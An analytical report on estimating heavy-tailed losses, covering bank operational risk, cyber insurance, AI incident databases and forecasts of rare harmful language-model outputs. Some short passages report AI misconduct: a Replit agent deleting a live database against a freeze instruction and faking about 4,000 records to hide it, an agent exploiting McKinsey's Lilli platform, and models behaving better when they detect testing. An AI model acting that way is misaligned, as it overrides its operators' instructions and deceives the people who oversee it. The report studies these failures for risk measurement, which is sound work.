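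The objections about incentives are stronger. Where past losses count, a reported loss raises a bank's capital requirement for ten years, so the bank has a reason to split the loss up or record it as something else. Improving its controls does not immediately lower the requirement. The formula also treats earthquakes, cyberattacks and clerical errors as though one process produced them. Basel II had required banks to use their own losses, other banks' losses, scenarios and indicators of how well their controls worked, and the 2016 proposal kept only the first of these.

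### What banks kept

Banks kept recording losses after the models were dropped. Moscadelli's 2016 presentation, *I rischi operativi tra Pillar 1 e Stress Test*, describes the collection of loss data as the basic component of the old approach that the new one would keep. Banks also share their records. Members of the industry consortium ORX, for example, report losses above €20,000 to a common database, where a bank that has never had a rogue trader can see what one cost another bank. Shevchenko and Peters warn that these databases typically lack the losses of companies that collapsed, so the worst cases are the most likely to be missing.

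Banks can also ask their managers about losses that have not happened. Studies reviewed by Shevchenko and Peters suggest that managers understand questions like "how often would we lose more than €1 billion?" much better than questions about a distribution's parameters. The answers are subjective, but they can take account of a new product or a weak control before it causes any loss.

The models kept a smaller role. According to Risk.net's *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, banks planned to reuse them under Pillar 2, the part of the rules in which supervisors review each bank's particular risks. A supervisor can still ask why ξ is 0.8 rather than 1.2, but the value no longer automatically sets the bank's minimum capital.

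## Cyber losses: disputed tails and shared causes

Under Basel II, banks counted hacking and computer failures as operational losses, alongside fraud and lawsuits. Researchers have since studied cyber losses separately, with much the same methods, and they disagree about whether the average loss is finite.

Studies disagree about whether cyber losses have a finite mean. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) measured data breaches by the number of people whose personal data were lost and found a tail index of about 0.7. An index below 1 implies an infinite mean. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) used three databases, separated attacks from mistakes, and found an index below 1 in most cases. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) found a finite mean in complaints to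 the Gendarmerie, the police force for rural France and the outskirts of its cities. *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020), by the security data research firm Cyentia Institute, reports that losses fit a lognormal, which always has a finite mean.

| Study | Data | Unit of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Reported breaches, 2000–2008 | Identities lost | α = 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Eling and colleagues | 3,564 American breaches listed by a privacy charity, 2005–2019 | Records | α = 0.43 for attacks, 0.50 for mistakes |
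| Eling and colleagues | 2,833 losses in Advisen, a commercial database, since 2001 | Dollars | α = 0.90 for attacks, 0.64 for mistakes |
| Eling and colleagues | 1,967 losses above $100,000 in SAS, a database of operational losses, since 2001 | Dollars | α = 0.97 for attacks, 1.15 for mistakes |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | 60,985 complaints with a stated loss, 2015–2019 | Euros | α = 1.24 |
| Cyentia Institute | Advisen losses over ten years | Dollars | Lognormal, median $196,000 |

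The case for an infinite mean is much stronger for records than for monetary losses. Eling and colleagues' four estimates for monetary losses come from only 34 to 87 losses above the threshold, and three of the four 95 percent intervals include 1. The exception, for losses in the Advisen data that were caused by mistakes, runs from 0.33 to 0.94.

The French result is less secure than it looks. Dacorogna and colleagues checked their index of 1.24 with Hill's estimator and got 1.04, with an interval of 0.73 to 1.82. But about 2,000 complaints were above their threshold of €10,000, and with that many, the formula they cite gives an interval of only about 1.0 to 1.1. The published interval appears to be ten times too wide. If so, their two methods disagree, and the mean may be only just finite.

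### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring some losses in records and others in money. A breach of 100 million records doesn't usually cost 100 times as much as a breach of one million. Suppose the cost rises with the square root of the number of records. A tenfold increase in cost then requires a hundredfold increase in records, so the tail index for money is twice the index for records. An index of 0.45 for records would become 0.9 for money, which is close to what Eling and colleagues found for attacks. However, Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, found no distinct pattern between the number of records affected and the size of the loss.

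Maillart and Sornette argue that the number of records lost per breach has a heavy tail largely because a few organisations hold data on an enormous number of people. An organisation can't lose more records than it holds, and they found that the largest possible breach grows as the organisation's size to the power of 1.3. If the number of organisations above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, as Zipf's law says, the tail index should be about 1/1.3, or 0.77, which is within the margin of error of their estimate.

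The threshold can matter just as much. For records exposed by mistakes in the Advisen data, one automatic method chose a threshold that left 2,055 events and gave an index of 0.38, while another chose one that left 27 events and gave an index of 0.74.

A very broad lognormal can resemble a power law over a limited range, which helps to explain how Cyentia found a lognormal in a database where others found a power law. Cyentia's median loss of $196,000, with 8 percent of losses above $20 million, implies such a lognormal (σ is about 3.3). It falls as fast as a power law with an index of about 0.6 around $20 million and about 0.9 around $1 billion. A power law with an index below 1 has an infinite mean, so an analyst who fitted only the losses in that range could easily conclude that the mean was infinite, although the lognormal's mean is about $44 million. If the power law at $20 million continued,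 losses above $1 billion would be nearly twice as common as under the lognormal, and losses above $100 billion about 20 times as common, but no company in Cyentia's data lost more than $5.1 billion.

The sources also record different things. Most of the French complaints came from individuals, usually victims of fraud, and the median loss was €522. Dacorogna and colleagues checked the 1,100 largest losses by hand because police officers had sometimes left out a decimal point, turning €500.00 into €50,000. A few such errors can create a false tail. In the Advisen data that Shevchenko and colleagues used, only 4,667 of 132,126 events had a stated loss, and 41 percent of those concerned companies that had contacted people or disclosed their details without permission. These cases often end in lawsuits, which make their costs public, while a company that pays a ransom without disclosing it may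 never appear. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) describes a long struggle to collect enough loss data, which ended only when an organisation founded by cyber insurers became a partner.

### Are the losses growing?

The period matters too, because the number of incidents has grown quickly and their severity may have grown. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) examined American data breaches from 2005 to 2015 and, as Eling and colleagues summarise it, found no upward trend in size or frequency. The worst event in a heavy-tailed record keeps getting larger as the record grows, so the news could often report the largest breach ever even if nothing about breaches had changed.

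Eling and colleagues found that attacks had increased exponentially, but they saw no significant change in severity. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), by contrast, reports that the median loss rose 15-fold, from $190,000 to almost $3 million. Some of that increase may have come after Eling and colleagues' data end, around 2020. They did see a weak sign of larger losses from attacks after 2018 in one of their two databases of monetary losses.

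The record is also least complete for recent years. Victims took an average of 182 days to notice an incident, and Advisen took another 836 days to add it to the database. Because of this delay of almost three years, the latest years in the record nearly always show fewer incidents than occurred.

### A tail that became thinner

A tail can also change because people change how they manage the danger. Kuypers and Maillart (2018), in *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience*, studied 60,767 incidents at one large American organisation between 2008 and 2015, measuring severity in staff hours. The 100 largest incidents took a quarter of all the hours. The tail index was about 1.5 for the whole period but generally rose over time, so the tail became thinner.

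Their clearest example is lost and stolen devices. Most incidents took little time to handle, but a small group of outliers accounted for 45 percent of the hours spent. When a missing laptop might contain trade secrets or personal data, staff had to search backups, work out what the laptop held and perhaps notify everyone affected. The organisation then encrypted all its disks, and the outliers disappeared. The rest of the distribution hardly changed, with a tail index of 1.89 before and 1.85 after.

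Kuypers and Maillart call such outliers dragon kings, and here we know what produced them. Encryption made the data unreadable to a thief, and most American states did not require companies to notify people about the loss of encrypted data. The organisation could therefore avoid the worst incidents without losing fewer laptops.

The evidence for a thinner tail across all incidents is weaker. From November 2012, staff had to open a ticket for every incident, however small. The extra tickets made large incidents a smaller share of the total without preventing any. Incidents that took more than a fixed number of hours arrived at a fairly steady rate over the whole period. The extra tickets can't explain why the laptop outliers disappeared, although luck might. The study covers only staff time, so it can't show whether lawsuits or lost business followed the same pattern.

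### One cause, many victims

All these estimates treat each victim's loss as a separate event. But thousands of organisations run the same software, so one flaw or faulty update can harm them all at once. Such correlated losses can add up to far more than any single company's loss.

In June 2017, destructive malware called NotPetya spread from tax-filing software used in Ukraine to companies around the world. It disrupted the shipping company Maersk, the delivery company FedEx and many others for weeks. *A Theory to Quantitatively Estimate and Bound Systemic Cyber Risk* (Pal, Duan and colleagues, 2025) puts the total damage at nearly $10 billion.

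Cyentia's 2020 study, which covers 103 extreme incidents from 2015 to 2019, counts each NotPetya victim as a separate incident. NotPetya accounts for nine of the 12 incidents in one quarter and about 20 percent of all losses in the study. The drug company Merck lost $1.3 billion, FedEx $1 billion and Maersk $300 million. Fitting a curve to this list treats these losses as separate draws of at most $1.3 billion each. Counted as a single event, NotPetya cost at least $3.5 billion, and probably much more, because Cyentia's total includes only victims with large public losses.

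In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The outage involved no attacker. Pal and colleagues cite a direct loss of at least $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. They expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of it. Two firms that analyse cyber risk gave early estimates of insured losses across the whole market, ranging from $400 million to $1.5 billion.

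Spread evenly, $5.4 billion is about $11 million per company, which is below Cyentia's $20 million threshold for an extreme loss. The real losses were uneven, but a correlated catastrophe can consist mostly of losses that look moderate when each company is considered separately.

Harm can also spread because companies depend on each other. In August 2025, a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes the effects on suppliers and the wider British economy. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit organisation, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion across about 5,000 organisations. Most of them had not been hacked, so a list of breaches would include only the carmaker.

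The largest cyber losses shared by several organisations usually involve a person or firm that the victims trusted. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest incidents that affected several organisations. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 account for 99 percent of the recorded losses.

A long record of separate breaches is of little help in estimating the risk that one shared flaw will cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect ten a year and will almost never have more than 25. If all the claims come from one shared flaw that someone exploits in one year out of 100, the average is still ten a year, but the bad year brings 1,000 claims. The insurer then has an 82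 percent chance of going twenty years without a claim. If it does, its claims record will look the same as that of an insurer with no risk.

### When pooling makes the risk worse

Insurance depends on pooling. A single house fire can ruin a family, but an insurer with 100,000 houses can predict its yearly losses fairly well. If losses have an infinite mean, however, pooling can make them less predictable, even when they are independent.

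Suppose 100 insurers each cover one company, and they agree to share, so that each now pays 1 percent of every company's loss. Before the agreement, an insurer paid more than $1 billion only if its own client lost more than $1 billion. Afterwards, it pays that much if any of the 100 clients loses more than $100 billion. (Several large losses could also add up to that amount, but this is much less likely.) There are 100 times as many clients who could cause the disaster, but the loss has to be 100 times as large. For n clients and a large x,

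P(average loss > x) ≈ n × P(X > nx) = n^(1−α) × P(X > x)

| Tail index α | How much rarer a loss 100 times as large is | Chance of an extreme payout after pooling 100 risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10 times higher |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 4 times higher |
| 1 | 100 times | About the same |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 10 times lower |
| 2 | 10,000 times | 100 times lower |

With α = 0.7, sharing makes each insurer four times as likely to face a ruinous payout, and all 100 face it in the same year.

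Pal, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sustainable Catastrophic Cyber-Risk Management in IoT Societies*, illustrate this with three standard distributions. When an insurer averages n independent losses from a bell curve, the spread shrinks by a factor of √n. With the Cauchy distribution, which has a tail index of 1, the spread stays the same. With the Lévy distribution, which has an index of 0.5, it grows by a factor of n. They then prove, for a broad family of distributions, that spreading money over more independent risks raises the loss that the insurer exceeds with any given small probability if the mean is infinite, and lowers it if the mean is finite.

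They also fitted 1,553 cyber losses from the SAS database and got a tail index of 0.62 or 0.81, depending on the method. In simulations with an index of 0.62, a cautious insurer became worse off with every risk it added.

Hardly any company could lose $100 billion, because few are worth that much. Any cap on losses makes the mean finite, so pooling works again once the pool is large enough. But Pal and colleagues show that a high cap may not help a pool of realistic size. For any number of risks and any level of disaster, pooling still makes the disaster more likely if the cap is high enough. When they simulated a tail index of 1 with a cap on each loss, adding risks made the insurer worse off at first and better off only once the pool was larger. Whether real cyber insurers are in this position depends on the cap and the tail index, and the estimates above don't establish the index.

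### Limits, exclusions and scenarios

Insurers don't have to wait for an answer, because they can cap their payouts themselves. Eling and colleagues report that most cyber policies cover less than $1 million. If losses above $100,000 follow a power law with an index of 0.7, a $1 million limit holds the average payout on them to about $432,000, and ordinary pooling works. But one in five of these losses exceeds the limit, and the customer has to pay the excess, which still has an infinite mean. Eling and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance leaves more than 90 percent of cyber losses uncovered.

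Even with limits on payouts, a few claims can determine whether an insurer makes or loses money in a year. Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, describe a French survey in which insurers paid out 167 percent of what they collected in premiums. Without four of the 182 claims, the figure would have been 85 percent, leaving room for a profit. If insurers respond by lowering limits too far, customers may leave. Some large French companies have already chosen to spend the money on security instead of insurance.

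A limit on each policy also does little to contain a correlated loss, since 1,000 claims of $1 million still cost $1 billion. Insurers therefore try to exclude some shared causes. After NotPetya, the insurer Zurich refused to pay the food company Mondelez, arguing that the attack was an act of war, which the policy excluded. The two sides settled, which Lopez and colleagues count as a victory for Mondelez. Lloyd's of London has since told its members to exclude state-sponsored attacks explicitly, but insurers may struggle to prove who was responsible. Many cyber policies also focus on malicious acts, which may partly explain why so little of the CrowdStrike loss was insured.

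Insurers use catastrophe scenarios for the shared causes they do cover. In one type, malware spreads from company to company like a disease, and the insurer varies how contagious it is. Lopez and colleagues note that WannaCry, which hit about 300,000 computers in May 2017, was only slightly more contagious than the minimum needed to spread. More contagious malware could do far more damage, so past outbreaks are a poor guide to how bad the worst one could be.

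In another scenario, a large cloud provider fails. If 600 of an insurer's customers use that provider and each has a $1 million limit, the insurer could owe up to $600 million. The insurer can calculate this maximum without any record of past cloud failures, but it has to know which provider each customer uses. Dependence on a few AI providers raises a similar concern.

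## The AI incident record: what it measures and what it leaves out

The public record of AI incidents is large, but most of it comes from news reports. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues pooled three databases in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) and counted 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They matched 1,901 of these to companies that file reports with the American securities regulator, and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 percent of those. The European Union and California require some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but neither law requires anyone to publish the reports (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026).

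### How an event becomes an entry

Members of the public and specialists submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes the database as a collection of "harms or near harms". Events that did not meet its criteria had accumulated in a backlog of "issues".

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to classify AI-related news events every day as incidents, hazards or neither. Another language model then assigns a severity based on three articles. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly have led to harm. Harm includes injury, disruption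 of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

The monitor does this when the event first enters, and it adds new articles to an event for only four days. Later articles will probably appear as a separate event. Four days is too short for many large harms. Lawsuits from the 2007–08 financial crisis, for instance, took about five years to settle. OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines serious incidents and disasters separately, but a disaster that developed slowly could enter the monitor as an ordinary incident.

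The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* It collects no incidents of its own, so if it shows the same trend as the database, that is not independent confirmation.

An entry in the AI Incident Database can cover one person or many thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm by American users. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Of those 12, six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were broader accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

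Fitting a curve to the number of harms per entry would produce a very heavy tail, but much of it would come from how editors group events. Cyentia's list of cyber losses had the opposite problem, because it listed NotPetya's victims separately. Neither list is wrong for its own purpose, but a tail estimate needs one rule for what counts as an event.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents. They warn that the databases they used are unlikely to include harms that build up over years, such as a loss of critical thinking, because those databases define an incident as a single event. They also expect sensational events, such as deepfake impersonations, to be over-reported, and problems that companies find in their own tests or that employees hide to be under-reported.

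Collecting more news would not solve this. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) started from more than 670 million articles and built software to merge reports of the same event, but they too record severity as a label rather than an amount.

### Ratings from 1 to 5

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University developed the list of harms behind the MIT ratings. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* left severity to later versions, so the MIT tracker added its own levels, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, explains how the tool applies them. A language model first summarises the incident and lists the harms. It then rates the severity of each of ten kinds of harm without seeing the original reports, because commentary in those reports had led to errors.

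Spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says on one page that the tool agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but says on another that it has not completed a systematic validation.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's data on 1,498 incidents as of June 10, 2026. Each incident has 30 ratings, because the tracker rates ten kinds of harm separately for direct, indirect and inferred effects. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5.

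Incident ratings alone can't be used to estimate a tail index, even though they look like the start of an exceedance curve, with many small losses and a few large ones. A tail index depends on how many times larger one loss is than another, and ratings give only their order. Hill's estimator, for example, uses the ratio of each loss to the threshold.

Suppose the other 322 incidents are all rated 2, 3 or 4, though some may be rated 0, for no recorded harm. Then 332 incidents reach at least level 2, and ten of them, about one in 33, reach level 5. If losses follow a power law from level 2 upwards, the tail index is ln(33.2) divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the smallest level-5 loss to the smallest level-2 loss.

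| Smallest level-5 loss, as a multiple of the smallest level-2 loss | Implied tail index |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 |

The same counts imply a finite mean in the first row and an infinite one in the other two. Only the invented boundaries differ.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* mentions quantifiable criteria for the levels. If the boundaries were in dollars, an analyst could make a rough estimate from the counts. The estimate would still depend heavily on ten incidents, and a few misrated 4s could change that number considerably. The top level also has no ceiling, so a loss a thousand times larger than any so far would get the same 5. The ratings therefore omit the information that matters most for the tail.

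### What the concentration indices show

Giudici and colleagues aim to rank the ten kinds of harm, not to estimate a tail. They don't want to assume that the step from level 1 to level 2 is the same size as the step from level 4 to level 5, so they adapt the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. For each kind of harm, they count the incidents at each of the five levels, separately for direct, indirect and inferred effects. The index then measures how unevenly the incidents are spread over the levels.

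Environmental harm has the highest score on their main index, 0.4612, and malicious content has the lowest, 0.3592. Environmental harm scores so high because nearly every incident is rated 1 for it, and their formula gives 0.4619 when all incidents have the same rating, whether that rating is 1 or 5. The top score therefore doesn't show that environmental harm is the worst. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports that only one incident is rated above 1 for direct environmental damage.

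Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high index value does not by itself indicate greater severity, more incidents or more people harmed. Their second measure, which accounts for the order of the levels, nearly reverses the ranking for direct effects, putting malicious content first and environmental harm last. They suggest that highly concentrated categories may deserve a closer look when people set priorities. For environmental harm, though, the index mostly reflects how little the database has recorded, and a database of single events tends to miss slow environmental damage.

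### Checking the record against driverless cars

California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision and the miles they drive, which allows a rare check on the AI Incident Database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the database.

Abraham and colleagues found 75 automated-vehicle incidents in the database from July 2014 to February 2025. They measured severity with a field for impact on national security. On that field, 33 incidents were rated negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, so 96 percent were negligible or minor. They warn that known fatal crashes do not have the top rating, including the 2018 collision in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Only one of the three substantial incidents was a collision, in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.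 The other two concerned a navigation app during a wildfire and allegations about how Tesla described its software.

The counts are not much better as a guide. From 2019 on, the database has at most four incidents a month, while California's records have up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series is only 0.12. Some of the mismatch arises because the database also includes other places and events that aren't collisions. But after Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost none, while the number of incidents in the database rose with the press coverage.

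The mileage reports supply the exposure data that is missing for most AI systems. Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California from December 2020 to November 2024, and the database lists 39 incidents for that period, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate appeared to fall over time, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Fewer incidents per use

Nobody publishes a usage figure for chatbots and AI agents comparable to mileage, but the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI agents, has tried to estimate one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's estimate that incidents grew by about 100 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350 percent a year. If so, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over those two years.

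The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on such things as banned accounts and reported content. The usage index combines the number of users, the number of messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending. The company recalculated the result 45 times, leaving out one or two of these series each time, and the ratio fell in 44 of the recalculations.

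Trout and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their estimate. It rests on three yearly points, some with missing data. The incident index mixes actual harm with attempts that companies blocked and claims that courts have not decided. Companies that spend more on detection also find more violations, which would make the true improvement larger than the estimate. But journalists may lose interest in failures as they become routine. If the share of incidents that reach the record had dropped by four-fifths, the improvement would disappear. That would be a very large drop in two years, so some real improvement seems likely, at least for ordinary failures.

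They also state that the ratio contains no information about the distribution of losses. Suppose a system produced 99 trivial incidents and one serious one per million uses, and developers then eliminated 80 of the trivial ones. The overall rate would fall by 80 percent, from 100 to 20 per million uses, but the rate of serious incidents wouldn't change. If usage also grew twentyfold, so would the number of serious incidents.

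Even if developers had reduced trivial and serious incidents equally, the total would still have risen, because usage grew faster than the number of incidents per use fell. More incidents mean more draws from the severity distribution, so the worst one is typically larger. A lower rate per use is reassuring for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot today, but an insurer that covers all the users also needs to know how large a single loss could be, which the rate doesn't measure.

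Trout and colleagues think the largest losses are already growing. They point to a chatbot that invented a refund policy for Air Canada in 2022, and to a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company blamed false claims in Google's AI search results for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. They may be right, but a few examples from a growing record can't show that the tail has changed.

### A forecast of the count

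Forecasts of incident numbers have the same limitation. Abraham and colleagues fitted a standard time-series model to the 75 automated-vehicle incidents and projected about 0.8 incidents a month for the year from March 2025. The 95 percent interval ran from −0.9 to 2.5, which includes impossible negative values, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a model designed for counts would be better.

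The model's larger omissions are exposure and severity. It projects future incidents from past ones, without accounting for how many miles cars will drive. If a company doubled its fleet, its collisions could double, and the forecast would not reflect that. The model also counts a fatal crash and a scraped bumper as one incident each.

Even a perfect forecast of the number of incidents isn't enough to predict how large the worst one will be. Suppose an analyst correctly predicts ten times as many incidents of every severity. The largest of n events grows as n^(1/α), where α is the tail index, so the typical worst event becomes about 3 times as large if α is 2, but 27 times as large if α is 0.7. The forecast is useful for deciding how many investigators to hire, but planning for the worst event also requires the tail index, which analysts can't estimate from the severity ratings.

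### Scoring an AI precursor

An event can be informative even if it does little or no harm. Trout and colleagues describe an AI agent that exploited a flaw in Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the platform's database and rewrite the instructions that govern its AI. More than 40,000 people use the platform, so someone with that access could have done much more harm than the agent did.

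A hypothetical case is easier to score. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills with internet access on and safeguards off, and the model submits malicious code to a real software project. The project's maintainer rejects the code, so nobody is harmed.

This event would rank at the bottom of a scale of harm done, but it is still a precursor because the model completed part of a path that could have led to serious damage. The American nuclear regulator scores reactor precursors by their chance of ending in core damage, given what had already failed.

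An AI equivalent would first need an end point as definite as core damage. For the software project, it might be malicious code reaching its users. The analyst would then list the remaining barriers and estimate how often each fails. If, to use invented numbers, the maintainer would accept such code one time in 20 and later checks would miss it one time in 10, the score would be 1 in 200.

This score is for a test with the safeguards deliberately turned off. If the safeguards fail to stop such an attempt one time in 100 in ordinary use, the same behaviour scores 1 in 20,000 in ordinary use. The first figure is useful to people who test models and the second to people who release them, so a report has to state which safeguards were on.

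Multiplying the numbers also assumes that the barriers fail independently, which is doubtful for AI. Unlike a diesel generator, a model can search for ways around a barrier, and a model that has worked around one restriction may be able to work around the next. Trout and colleagues give the example of a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes. It then faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion, which made the failure harder to notice. The failure rates could also change with every new model, whereas a nuclear plant can run with the same type of pump for decades.

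AI researchers have one advantage over nuclear engineers, who can't repeatedly corrode a reactor lid to see how often it bursts. AI researchers can replay an event many times and measure how often the model takes the dangerous step. But if a model can tell a replay from real use, it may behave better in the replay, which would make the measured rate too low.

Finally, an analyst cannot estimate how often models take such steps from a score for one event. The estimate also requires the number of comparable test runs and working sessions in which nothing happened, and some assurance that the developers look for these events and report all of them. US law requires nuclear operators to report such events at their plants.

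### What a tail estimate would need

An analyst who wanted to estimate the tail of AI harm from incidents would need a record with the following:

- A common unit, such as deaths, dollars or people affected, with an amount for each event and a range where the amount is uncertain. The record should update these amounts as lawsuits and investigations finish. It also needs a rule for grouping, so that a fault in one model that harms a thousand companies counts as one event with a thousand victims.
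- A known threshold, above which nearly every event enters the record whether or not journalists notice it. The banks that pool their losses use €20,000. For AI, it could be any death or any loss above $1 million. With about 50 events above the threshold, an analyst could begin to estimate a tail index, though with a wide margin.
- Exposure, in units that suit the system, such as miles for cars, conversations for chatbots and hours of unsupervised work for agents. It should be broken down by model version and by the safeguards in use, so that analysts can tell when old data no longer describe current systems.
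- Near misses with information about barriers. Each report should state what the model did, which safeguards were on, which of them failed, what finally stopped the event, and whether that was a working barrier or luck.

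## Testing AI models for rare failures before they happen

Developers can run an AI model millions of times before release, which nobody can do with a reactor or a war, so they can learn how it fails without waiting for incidents. But even a large test is small compared with deployment. If 1,000 test queries produce no dangerous answer, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 dangerous answers per 1,000 queries. At that rate, a billion queries would produce three million dangerous answers, and people send language models billions of queries a day.

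*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get more information from the same test by measuring how close each query came to producing a bad answer. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might get 9,999 refusals and one dangerous answer. The chance that a query gets a bad answer is its elicitation probability, p. Like the score of a nuclear precursor, p can be informative even if the test produced no bad answers.

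### Extending a line from the ten riskiest queries

The tester first estimates p for each query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the model's probability of writing a particular harmful sentence. The next step converts p to a score, with higher scores for riskier queries:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

On this scale, the riskiest queries often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

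ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The tester fits this line to the ten highest scores by ordinary regression. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed, which the tester converts back to a probability:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

pₙ = e^(−e^(−ψₙ))

The paper prints b with the opposite sign in the first of these formulas, apparently by mistake. Extreme value theory, which banks used for their largest losses, gives some reason to expect a straight line. A straight line corresponds to a shape parameter ξ of zero for the scores, though Jones and colleagues offer only an informal argument for that value.

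Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a = −8.00 and b = −27.9.

| Query | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| Riskiest 1 in 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| Riskiest 1 in 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| Riskiest 1 in 1 million | −1.76 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

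If the line continued indefinitely, a billion queries with one answer each would produce about 30 bad answers. More than 95 percent of these would come from the riskiest 0.1 percent of queries, and a test of 1,000 queries contains only about one query that risky.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, tried the method on requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, so the largest extrapolation was 900-fold.

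The straight-line method's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. With 1,000 test queries, the straight-line method's average error fell to a factor of between 16 and 29, depending on the size of the deployment. Its forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

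They also report that 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If this figure and the average miss cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, and the typical forecast was much closer than the average miss suggests.

Another set of forecasts estimated the chance of at least one bad answer in a whole deployment:

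1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to succeed. Forecasts that extrapolated from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to calculate but ignores every other way to give the same information. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and counted any answer that contained a key term. Forecasts of the highest probability were then off by a factor of only about 1.5. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

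### Queries unlike those in the test

The same method did worse on prompts from real people. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Part of the error in any such forecast comes from chance, since ten scores can't determine a line precisely. The true curve may also bend beyond the range of the test. The problem is more serious when deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test lacks. This resembles a dragon king, because a line fitted to ordinary queries can't predict failures that arise in a different way.

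Suppose that, in the worked example, someone discovers a trick that works half the time, and one deployment query in 10 million uses it. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the trick. In a billion deployment queries, the trick would appear about 100 times and produce about 50 bad answers, more than the 30 forecast from all the other queries.

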